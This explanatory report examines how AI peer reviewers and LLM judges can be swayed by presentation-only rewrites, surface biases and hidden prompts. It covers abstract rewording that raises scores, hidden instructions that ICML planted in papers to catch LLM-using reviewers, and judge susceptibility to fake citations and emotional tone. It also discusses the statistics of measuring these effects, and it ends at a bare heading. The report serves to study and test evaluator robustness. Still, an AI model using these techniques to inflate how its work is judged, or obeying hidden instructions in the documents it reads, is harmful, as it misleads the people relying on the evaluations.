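# How far LLM-based screening is swayed by the surface of a submission

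## What is LLM-based screening, and which features of a submission are superficial?

LLM-based screening is the use of a large language model (LLM) to score, sort or comment on submissions before a person reads them, or in place of a human reader. Conferences, journals, employers and examiners have begun to try it. The best-studied case is scientific peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Peer review is under pressure from the growing number of submissions. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, and that the committee overseeing their review had 28,000 people.

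One worry about such systems is that wording alone can change a score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstract of a paper. GPT 5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model instructed to act as a reviewer, recommended borderline rejection with the original abstract and borderline acceptance with the new one. In another example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash raised its score from 3 (reject) to 6 (marginally above the acceptance threshold) on a ten-point scale after a rewording meant to keep the abstract's exact meaning. The written review also had warmer remarks on strengths, fewer complaints and a higher score for the soundness of the research.

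The team selected both cases as illustrations, and an LLM had scored each new abstract higher than a batch of alternatives. The cases show that a swing this large can happen, but not how often.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a general-purpose LLM with a prompt but no special training in reviewing. In Lin Li and colleagues' set-up, software converts the PDF into plain text with simple markup. The model receives that text along with reviewing instructions and the target venue's scoring rubric. For ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the output must include a summary; scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution; lists of strengths and weaknesses; questions for the authors; and an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept).

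The instructions can be almost empty or quite elaborate. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) told their AI reviewer to keep very high standards and, when unsure, to reject a bad paper and accept a good one.

AAAI built a more elaborate system for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked each paper in five stages for errors in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to test mathematics and code snippets, and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

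An LLM normally generates text by sampling each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so it can give the same paper a different score under the same prompt. How much the score varies depends a lot on the model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) ran six AI reviewers over the same 150 papers. Two reviews of one paper by the same language model differed by 0.12 points on average for the most consistent model and 0.81 for the least consistent. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, LLM judges graded every submission four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

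A weaker model given less to read is even less consistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) used the older GPT-4o-mini to rate 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts alone. The rankings from any two runs correlated at 0.36 on average, where 1 would mean an identical order.

So a single review of each version is weak evidence of whether the wording mattered. Lin Li and colleagues therefore drew eight reviews per paper and averaged the results. Averaging removes only noise, however. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three of the six reviewers rated between 96 and 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions, and extra runs would not close that gap. A consistent reviewer is also not necessarily a good one. *Into the Unknown* suggests that GPT-6 Astra's inconsistent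 judgments fell more often on submissions that were failing on other grounds anyway.

### How much hangs on the output

LLM-based screening can be used for jobs with very different stakes. Checks of format and eligibility have the lowest stakes. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026 used LLMs to screen papers before review, and conferences rarely disclose this kind of automation. A related tool, the AI-text detector, estimates whether an LLM wrote a text but does not judge its quality. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran a detector from the company Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, and 273 of them (28.2%) received the highest possible AI score. A paper that fails a check like these may never reach a reviewer, so the checks are low-stakes only if a person looks at what the software flags.

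Comments for authors carry less risk because the people deciding on the paper don't have to see them. Before the deadline of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a Google tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, and ICML hid that feedback from reviewers and chairs. In a similar trial at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, authors see AI reviews of their papers only after they have answered the human ones, and then fill in a survey on accuracy and usefulness. Participation does not affect decisions, according to the study page, the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026).

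AI has a larger role when it writes a review that accompanies the human ones, as it did at AAAI in 2026. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date. Every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two from people. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, but the senior committee members who chose papers for the second round could see it, so it could still affect which papers advanced.

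The trial ended with a voluntary survey that drew 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. Biswas and colleagues report that 13.8% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, while 55.6% disagreed. These are self-reports, and people do not always notice what influenced them. Because the system gave no scores, the pilot could not test what happens when a venue sorts papers by an AI rating.

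NeurIPS 2026 is testing a looser form of assistance. For reviewers who consent, it randomly assigns each paper to one of three conditions: no LLM, open-ended LLM use, or LLM use with structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Outside the trial, reviewers may not share submissions with any LLM that the conference has not approved. NeurIPS decisions were due on 24 September, but neither NeurIPS nor EMNLP appears to have published trial results yet.

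LLM-based screening has the greatest consequences in triage, where the AI score decides which submissions people read at all. The clearest official example is Agents4Science 2025, a small and deliberately unusual conference for papers with AI systems as authors. Three LLMs reviewed every submission under the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines, and human experts looked only at papers that scored above 4.0. No major conference is known to have used LLMs for its first cut in this way. Support for going further is growing, however. King and Worthington claim that AI reviews now beat even unusually good human ones on every measure they could construct.

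### Use that nobody announced

Most LLM use in peer review probably happens outside official trials. Pangram, an AI-detection company, classified the 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It labelled 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated, 43% as entirely human, and the rest as AI-edited to varying degrees.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) cites a control test on more than 10,000 reviews from 2022, before LLM tools were widely available. The detector marked none of them as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited. This is good evidence that it rarely flags purely human text, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish a review written by an LLM from one that a person drafted and an LLM then polished heavily. ICLR also allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, and a detector cannot determine whether they did. The 21% is therefore best taken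 as an estimate of AI-written reviews, an unknown share of which were undeclared.

Some ICML 2026 reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs at all. To check, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out that would make an LLM include telltale phrases in its review, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers attached to those papers had broken the rule. This method catches only reviewers who give the file to an LLM and leave the phrases in, so the true number of violations must be higher.

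An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that it was much higher. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and that 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that the policy ruled out. The survey had 1,486 responses at a conference with over 17,000 reviewers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. ICML had assigned the two policies at random for a subset of papers and reviewers, and the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But because more than a fifth of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM anyway, this comparison of policies provides little evidence about how reviews with and without an LLM differ.

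### Substance and presentation

Whether a higher score after rewording is a fault in the screening depends on what the rewording changed. Substance is the content of a submission apart from its wording, such as a paper's methods, data, proofs and results. Presentation is the wording, framing, order and layout of that content. Experiments in this field rely on presentation-only rewrites, which are meant to change a submission's presentation without changing its substance.

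Prompt injection means placing instructions to the LLM inside a submission, often hidden from human readers. It is a different problem from visible rewording because major conferences forbid it and can reject a paper for it. Baumann and colleagues point out that visible rewording breaks no current conference policy, and authors can acknowledge that an LLM helped them with it.

Presentation is a surface feature of a submission, but it does matter. ICLR's rubric scores it separately, based on writing style, clarity and how well the paper relates itself to earlier work. If a rewrite makes a paper clearer and its presentation score rises, the AI reviewer has worked as intended. The soundness score covers the technical claims, the methods and whether the evidence supports the central claims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*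 They accept that clarity and exposition count, and ask whether rewriting that preserves content shifts judgements of merit. By this standard the Gemini example is a failure, since the soundness score rose although the experiments had not changed.

The overall rating is harder to interpret than the separate scores because it legitimately includes some credit for clear writing, and no rubric specifies how much. A small rise after a good rewrite could therefore be fair.

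Even a soundness rating can reasonably change when only the writing does. Bad writing can make good evidence hard to find, and a reviewer who misses a control experiment in one version and finds it in the next is right to think better of the paper. This explanation is hard to rule out when the full text has been rewritten. It is much less plausible when only the abstract has changed, because the text describing the control experiment is the same in both versions.

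Claims are also hard to classify, because they are partly surface and partly substance. Ming Li and colleagues vary six features of a paper, including the complexity of its vocabulary and syntax, how assertively it states its novelty, and how broadly it frames the scope of its results. Fancier vocabulary doesn't change the claims, but a broader scope makes them larger on the same evidence, even if the rewriter stays within what the evidence supports. Hedges ("may", "suggests") and boosters ("clearly", "demonstrates") also change claims, by weakening or strengthening them. Since soundness depends on how well the evidence supports the claims, a careful reviewer should give a paper with bolder claims and the same evidence the same soundness score or a lower one.

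Someone also has to decide when two versions are equal in merit. Lin Li and colleagues define this through human judgement. Let V(x) be the score that a consensus of responsible experts would give manuscript x. A rewritten version x′ has the same merit if

|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε allows for the ordinary noise of human review. The AI reviewer is at fault if its own score for x′ is much higher than for x although this condition holds. The definition has the advantage that two versions need not match sentence by sentence, only in what experts would make of them. The trouble is that nobody can observe V directly. It also assumes that experts see through the wording. If a rewrite impressed them as much as it impressed the machine, the definition would count it as a real improvement. In practice the team tried to hold merit fixed by confining the rewriting to the abstract, about 3.5% of a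 conference paper's text.

Rewrites of whole papers are riskier, because the LLM sometimes changes more than style. When Baumann and colleagues checked theirs, most of the changes were stylistic, but some versions contained new interpretations of the results that the experiments did not support. Those additions make the paper's substance worse, so an experiment that treats such a version as a presentation-only rewrite does not isolate the effect of presentation.

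## How can the effect of presentation be measured apart from substance?

Across many papers, an AI reviewer probably scores the more polished ones higher, but that proves little about the effect of polish, because strong papers also tend to be better written. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI reviewer adds one point for every standard deviation of substance (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average) and adds nothing for polish. If substance and polish correlate at 0.5 across papers, a paper one standard deviation more polished than average will still score half a point higher on average, so the reviewer will look biased even though it isn't.

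Statistical adjustment only partly separates presentation from substance. Comparing papers of equal substance requires a measure of substance, and researchers usually use human review scores, which are noisy and may themselves depend on the writing. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlational study by Kousha and Thelwall in which text length and linguistic complexity were more closely associated with ChatGPT's research evaluations than with experts' in many fields. ChatGPT may be biased towards long, complex prose, or long, complex papers may contain more substance and ChatGPT may give more credit for it than experts do.

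### Matched versions of one paper

Experiments therefore compare a paper with presentation-only rewrites of itself.

The first step is choosing the papers. Ming Li and colleagues drew 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human rating, so their results cover both weak and strong papers. Lin Li and colleagues took their main results from 80 rejected papers, whose authors have the most to gain from a better score. This sample is sensible for studying that incentive, but its average is a poor guide to submissions in general. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used only unpublished preprints, because a published paper may have been in the AI reviewer's training data.

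An LLM rewrites each paper in two opposite directions. In Ming Li and colleagues' study, for example, the LLM writes two versions of the same original, one presenting the paper's novelty more assertively and the other more cautiously. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with confident and hesitant wording for 504 papers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each section without seeing the rest of the paper, so that it would not bring in content from elsewhere.

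It is worth checking that the intended feature really changed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted hedges and boosters per 1,000 words:

| Version | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| High-confidence | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Low-confidence | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The rewriting worked, but the low-confidence version is much further from the original than the high-confidence one. A gap between their screening results could therefore come mostly from a penalty for heavy hedging, which can only be determined by comparing each version with the original.

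Researchers must also check that rewriting preserved the content. This is the hardest step, and no current method does it well. They then give the AI reviewer one unlabeled version at a time, without showing it the others, and ideally have it review each version several times. Finally, they subtract the original's score from the rewritten version's score for each paper, using the same reviewer and instructions for both.

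### Putting a number on the effect

Write r̄ᵢ for the average rating of paper i in its original form, taken over repeated reviews, and r̄ᵢ′ for the average rating of its rewritten version. Over n papers, the mean score shift is

ΔS = (1/n) Σᵢ (r̄ᵢ′ − r̄ᵢ).

With rewrites in opposite directions there is a second useful quantity. If r̄ᵢ⁺ and r̄ᵢ⁻ are the ratings of the two rewritten versions, then

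(r̄ᵢ⁺ − r̄ᵢ) − (r̄ᵢ⁻ − r̄ᵢ) = r̄ᵢ⁺ − r̄ᵢ⁻.

The original's rating drops out, along with any luck in it.

Many studies also report an attack success rate, the share of papers whose score rises enough to count as a success. There are two main definitions of success. Yang and colleagues require the mean rating to rise by at least one point. Lin Li and colleagues require a higher mean and a p-value below 0.05 in a one-sided rank-sum test on eight reviews each of the original and rewritten versions. The test ranks all 16 ratings together, and p is the probability that the rewritten version's ratings would rank at least this high by chance alone.

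Lin Li and colleagues give a hypothetical illustration in which eight reviews of the original abstract produce the ratings 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3, and eight reviews of the new one produce 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5. The mean rises by 1.25, from 3.875 to 5.125. The two sets overlap only at the rating 5, and an exact rank-sum test gives p ≈ 0.0006. The hypothetical paper counts as a success under both definitions. The new ratings also vary less, which could make an editor trust them more.

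It is easy to construct cases where the definitions disagree:

| Original ratings | New ratings | Rise in mean | p | Rise of at least one point? | Higher mean with p < 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 | 1.0 | 0.21 | yes | no |

Under the p-value rule, a small shift can count as a success if the reviewer is very consistent, and under the one-point rule, an erratic reviewer can produce successes by chance. The p-value rule also wouldn't work on the data from Yang and colleagues, who collected three reviews per version. With three ratings against three, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every new rating is higher than every old one. The two studies' success rates therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

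The reported gains are also hard to compare because they average over different sets of papers. Yang and colleagues' gain of 1.21 points is an average over all papers. Lin Li and colleagues' gains of 1.31 and 0.88 points, for their two reviewer models, cover only the papers where the attack succeeded, about 38% of the total. If the other papers' scores had not changed, the 1.31-point gain would shrink to about 0.5 points over the whole sample.

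Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead count how often each version of a paper gets the higher score and test whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. They also count decision flips, where one version scores above an acceptance threshold of 4.5 and the other below it. Decision flips are close to what a conference cares about, but their frequency depends heavily on how near a model's scores are to the threshold. Two of the six reviewers gave average scores of around 7 or 8, so their decisions almost never flipped, even when they clearly preferred one version.

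### Noise from run to run

Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured noise by having each AI reviewer rate each of ten papers ten times. The ratings of a single paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5, but 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

If σ is this standard deviation and each version gets m reviews, the measured shift for one paper has a standard error of σ√(2/m). With three reviews per version, a paper whose rewriting made no difference would still gain a full point by chance less than 1% of the time if σ = 0.5, and about 16% of the time if σ = 1.24. A success rate based on the one-point rule therefore means little unless the reviewer's σ is reported with it.

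With 504 papers, one review per version is enough for a decent estimate of the mean shift in score, because the noise in that mean is only about 0.03 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same design reveals very little about any single paper. When native-style and non-native-style English were compared, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native-style version of 11.1% of papers and only the non-native-style version of 10.9%. The decision differed between versions for more than a fifth of the papers, with no sign of a preference for either style. The difference between the two rates measures the average effect of style on acceptance.

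Ming Li and colleagues similarly found that their rankings of papers were quite stable between standard and strict reviewing instructions, with a correlation of 0.86. But how much a paper gained from rewriting under one set of instructions was almost uncorrelated with how much it gained under the other (0.08).

This design can show that rewriting changes scores on average, but it provides little evidence about which papers benefit, because each AI reviewer usually reviewed a manuscript only once under each set of instructions. Its single review of an original is compared with its reviews of all 12 single-feature rewrites from each rewriting model, so if the original's score is high or low by chance, all of those comparisons are affected.

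For the same reason, counting reviews can overstate the amount of evidence. Ming Li and colleagues collected 42,396 reviews, but of only 120 papers. They correctly averaged within each paper first, then computed their margins of error by resampling whole papers.

Consistent scores on repeated reviews of a paper don't guarantee similar scores for equally good versions of it. Yang and colleagues found standard deviations of only 0.10 to 0.28 over three reviews of the same paper, but they ran their two Claude reviewers at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same output each time. Such a reviewer could consistently give one version a 4 and an equally good version a 5. The spread of scores across several neutral rewrites of one paper would be a better yardstick.

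### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Some experiments search for a version that scores well, and the search itself introduces bias. Lin Li and colleagues usually generated 20 new abstracts per paper over five rounds. They scored each abstract with six reviews and carried the best one forward if it beat the current version.

If all 20 abstracts were equally good and a single rating had a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of the 20 averages would still be about 0.4 points above the true value. With a standard deviation of 1.24, it would be about 0.9 points too high. An experimenter who reported the winning score from the search would therefore be mistaking chance variation for an effect.

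The remedy is to review the winner again and ignore the scores that selected it. Lin Li and colleagues appear to have done this, since their final comparison uses eight independently sampled reviews rather than the six from the search. Their combined result still has a smaller bias because it takes the best of three rewriting strategies. Three chances at p < 0.05 can produce a false success for up to about 14% of papers instead of 5%, but that is well below the 38% they report.

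Yang and colleagues ran up to eight rounds of revision per paper, and their description of the final evaluation doesn't mention new reviews. If they reused the scores that identified the best version, the reported gain of 1.21 points could be inflated. But their scores have so little noise that picking the best of eight averages would account for at most about 0.2 points of that gain.

### Low first scores that rise anyway

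A paper with a very low first score is probably a weak paper that also had bad luck. The bad luck probably won't repeat, so the paper's next score will tend to be higher even if the text doesn't change. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If papers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and reviewer noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a paper that scored two points below average in one review will score 0.4 points higher, on average, in a second review of the same text. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.24, the average increase will be 1.2 points, which is as large as the effects that these studies report for rewriting.

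Ming Li and colleagues found that among papers GPT-5.5 had first rated between 1 and 3, even rewrites meant to weaken the presentation raised the score, by 0.4 to 0.8 points when GPT-5.5 was also the rewriter. Among papers GPT-5 mini had first rated 8 or higher, rewrites meant to improve the presentation lowered the score. Li and colleagues note that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may explain part of this.

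The study's own data suggest that chance in the AI reviewer's first score explains most of the apparent difference in effect between weak and strong papers. When papers were sorted by that score, the average effect of a rewrite combining all six features ranged from +1.42 for the lowest group to −0.88 for the highest. When the same papers were sorted by human rating, which is unaffected by chance in the AI's scoring, the average effects were all between +0.10 and +0.28. Human and AI ratings correlate only moderately, so sorting by human rating would shrink a real difference between weak and strong papers, but it is unlikely to shrink it this much.

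So a claim that weak papers are easier to inflate needs care. Lin Li and colleagues make such a claim, but they average eight reviews before sorting, which largely protects their result from a spurious rise. In the example above, this averaging reduces the spurious rise from 0.4 to 0.06 points with the less noisy reviewer, and from 1.2 to 0.3 with the noisier one. Using one set of reviews to sort the papers and another to measure the change would remove it entirely.

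### What the rewriter does besides the rewriting

An LLM asked to make a paper more assertive will make other changes too. It may fix typos, smooth transitions and replace the author's habits with its own. Some AI reviewers may score the paper higher for these changes, especially since LLMs tend to score text by themselves or similar models above other text. Comparing the original with a single rewrite can't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of assertiveness.

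Ming Li and colleagues' results show this mixture. Averaged over all 12 rewrites, half of them in each direction, Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by about 0.2 points, while Qwen 3.5 Flash raised its scores by about 0.1 under standard instructions. Averaging over opposite directions should roughly cancel the effects of the intended features, so these shifts probably come largely from the rewriting itself. A study that used only assertive rewrites and only Sonnet 5 could easily have concluded that assertiveness lowers scores.

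Comparing the two opposite versions with each other largely solves this, because an LLM has written both. Reber and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a related method for reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. They rewrite each text twice. Take a confidently worded text x, let H(x) be a hedged rewrite, and let C(H(x)) be a rewrite of that version back into confident wording. The estimated effect of confidence is the average of

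score(C(H(x))) − score(H(x)).

The comparison doesn't use the original text's score. Both texts compared have the LLM's writing habits, so the effects of those habits should cancel, leaving the effect of the difference in confidence. For texts that start out hedged, the procedure is reversed.

The cancelling works only if a second pass through the LLM has no side effects beyond those of the first. That is a strong assumption for whole papers, since each extra pass could drop a qualification or alter a claim. Double rewriting also can't separate features that tend to occur together, such as confidence and brevity. To separate such features, Macharla Vasu and colleagues lined up matching sentences and changed only the hedges or only the boosters.

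### Did the content survive?

These comparisons assume that the substance stayed the same. Some studies use rules to protect it. Yang and colleagues let the LLM rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion freely, but only rephrase the methods and the analysis of results. It could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Ming Li and colleagues used software to compare citations, labels, equations, code and image files with the original, and discarded versions with violations that the LLM could not repair.

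Rules like these keep the evidence fixed more reliably than the argument. Yang and colleagues allow rewrites to delete direct admissions that the experiments are insufficient. In one of their examples, the reviewer had complained about a missing analysis of computational cost, and the rewritten discussion added one. Both changes left the numbers in the results tables the same, but it's hard to call either one purely presentational.

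Automatic similarity scores are the easiest check to run. Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted passages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured how close each rewritten passage was to the original. All four kinds of rewrite scored between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is the maximum. A second measure, based on shared words and word pairs, gave scores of 0.992 to 0.998.

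These figures are too high to be informative. The low-confidence version had nine times as many hedges as the original and still scored 0.998. A measure that barely changes after an edit of that size would probably also miss a handful of altered claims. Between 57 and 80% of the sentences were identical to the originals, which raises the average further.

AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports the facts in another, was more sensitive. It scored the low-confidence rewrites at 0.895 and the other three kinds at 0.963 to 0.982. When the researchers removed hedges and boosters from the texts before comparing them, the low-confidence score rose to 0.935, so much of the gap came from the hedges. Because a hedge also weakens a claim, that part of the gap is not purely an error. The score still stayed below the others, which suggests that the low-confidence rewrites differed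 in more than their hedges.

Another option is to ask an LLM whether two texts mean the same thing. Lin Li and colleagues did this for their meaning-preserving abstracts, but they used the same model that had written the abstracts, so it was likely to miss any change in meaning that it had missed while writing.

Human reading is slower and more revealing. In Yang and colleagues' study, three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. They rated five aspects from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved):

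| Aspect | Mean score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

Only 20 of the 30 pairs reached the preset threshold for counting as preserved. Yang and colleagues take the pattern of scores as consistent with unchanged scientific content, because the low marks fall on framing. That seems too generous, since readers judged the main claims to be partly different on average, and a paper's claims are a large part of what reviewers assess. The score for results is also odd, because the rules barred any change to the numbers. Either the readers were reacting to new descriptions of the same results, or they were somewhat unreliable. Including a few identical pairs would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

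Still, the failures can't explain all the score gains. The attacks succeeded on 75.1% of papers. If the 30 pairs are typical, then even if every paper with altered content was among those successes, about 42% of all papers would still have gained at least a point with their content judged intact. This bound is rough because it relies on only 30 pairs, but it is well above zero.

### Testing in both directions

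A test of an AI reviewer should check that its score moves little when only the wording of a paper changes, and a lot when someone plants a real flaw. The second check is needed because a reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would pass the first and still be useless.

According to Ming Li and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) built a test of this kind by disrupting the links between a paper's results, its interpretation of them and its claims, using meaning-preserving edits as controls. Planting a flaw also changes the wording, so without these controls a lower score might reflect the new wording rather than the flaw.

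Two hypothetical reviewers show why a test should measure responses to both wording and substance. Reviewer A's score changes by 0.1 points after a rewording and by 0.1 after a serious flaw is added. Reviewer B's score changes by 0.4 points after the rewording and by 2 after the flaw. B can tell a sound paper from a seriously flawed one, although A would look more robust in a test of wording alone.

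The mean score shift is not enough to measure the effect of wording, because a reviewer that raised half the papers by a point and lowered the other half by a point would have a mean shift of zero. Ming Li and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the shift regardless of direction. With a noise of 0.5 points, however, two single reviews of an identical text differ by about 0.56 points on average, so only movement beyond that counts as an effect of wording.

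A finding of no effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that LLM reviewers had no clear preference between native-style and non-native-style English. To test whether their method could detect a preference, they told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the comparison on 126 papers. The reviewers then favoured the native-style version more often than the other, by a factor of 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

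The check failed for the other two models. Qwen3 VL's ratio of 1.7 could have been due to chance, and GLM4.7 showed no preference. The models may have ignored the instruction, or noise may have hidden the effect. Either way, the original finding of no preference is weaker evidence for those two. Even where the check worked, it shows only that the method can detect a strong bias, and a slight one might still go unnoticed.

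### What a small shift does in triage

Even a shift of less than half a point on a ten-point scale can matter, depending on how a venue uses the score. It matters more when submissions compete for a fixed number of places.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and sends only those with the highest AI scores to human reviewers. Assume the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is realistic enough, since those in Yang and colleagues' calibration test had standard deviations of 0.74 to 1.21 points within the accepted and rejected groups. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean, 159 papers (15.9%) pass.

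Now let half the authors, chosen at random, rewrite their papers and gain 0.45 points each. That is close to the average gain from a combined rewrite by Opus 4.8 under strict reviewing in Ming Li and colleagues' study. With the number of places fixed, the cutoff c has to rise until

½[1 − Φ(c − 0.45)] + ½[1 − Φ(c)] = 0.159,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The solution is c ≈ 1.25. About 21% of the rewriters pass and 11% of the others, so rewriting doubles an author's chances. The same calculation for a smaller gain, and for one about as large as Yang and colleagues' average, gives:

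| Gain from rewriting | New cutoff | Rewriters who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 17% | 15% |
| 0.45 | 1.25 | 21% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 28% | 4% |

With a gain of 0.45, about 27 of the 159 places go to different papers. The papers that lose their places scored between 1.00 and 1.25, and their replacements originally scored between 0.80 and 1.00. If the original scores reflected merit, the average quality of the papers that pass would barely drop. The harm from a gain of this size is mostly unfairness to authors who didn't rewrite. Quality would suffer more if gains varied a lot between papers, because weaker papers could then rise further.

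With a fixed score threshold, like the one at Agents4Science, rewriting would add work for the human reviewers instead of lowering the pass rate of papers that weren't rewritten. Of those papers, 15.9% would still pass, compared with 29% of the rewritten ones, and the reviewers would have 225 papers to read instead of 159.

If every author rewrites and gains the same amount, each still has a 15.9% chance of passing because the number of places is fixed. But a single author who did not rewrite would then pass only about 7% of the time.

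## What sways language models when they judge texts, and why?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. LLMs graded chatbot answers before they reviewed papers, and AI developers routinely use LLM judges to rank their systems. Most of what researchers know about the judges' biases comes from grading chatbot answers, because these are short and easy to change one feature at a time.

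In most of these experiments, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. An AI reviewer usually scores one paper at a time, so the results may not apply to it. But *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that deliberate attacks work both when the judge compares two texts and when it scores one, and that their success depends heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

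### Old biases in new models

LLM judges have been known since 2023 to favour answers for their position in the pair, for their length, and for being the judge's own. The models have changed a lot since then, so the early figures are mostly of historical interest.

The most useful retest is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026). They ran nine tests from an earlier benchmark, CALM, and three of their own on two of CALM's original judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In every pair of answers, the dataset labelled one as better. The researchers told the judges to ignore the order and length of the answers.

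The researchers sent each original prompt twice to see how many verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that number from the number that changed after an edit. If 10 of 100 verdicts change on repetition and 26 change after an edit, the excess is 16. The table gives this excess per 100 verdicts.

| What changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
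| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Fake citation added to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Fake citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone given to either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared from the 2026 models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that it was already negligible in five models from 2024 and 2025, but that test was much easier because the judge saw two identical answers and could declare a tie. GPT-4o showed almost no position bias there, yet it changed 21 of 100 verdicts beyond chance when Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two different answers and required a winner. Smaller and older judges still show the bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark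 whose judges include GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, the judges favored the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in 4.2%.

The effect of length has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often than the same answers without padding. The 2026 judges chose them less often, by 10 to 19 percentage points when the better answer was padded. CALM padded only the worse answer, so a judge that marks padding down looks perfectly robust in that test. It is debatable whether marking it down is a fault, because the padding consisted of redundant phrases that made the answer less clear. But the results suggest that adding filler is no longer a good way to get a frontier model to favor a text.

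Models between these generations differ in how much they favor longer answers. Soumik had judges compare 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that should have earned a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the last two are hard to distinguish from zero. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

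### Formatting, citations and tone

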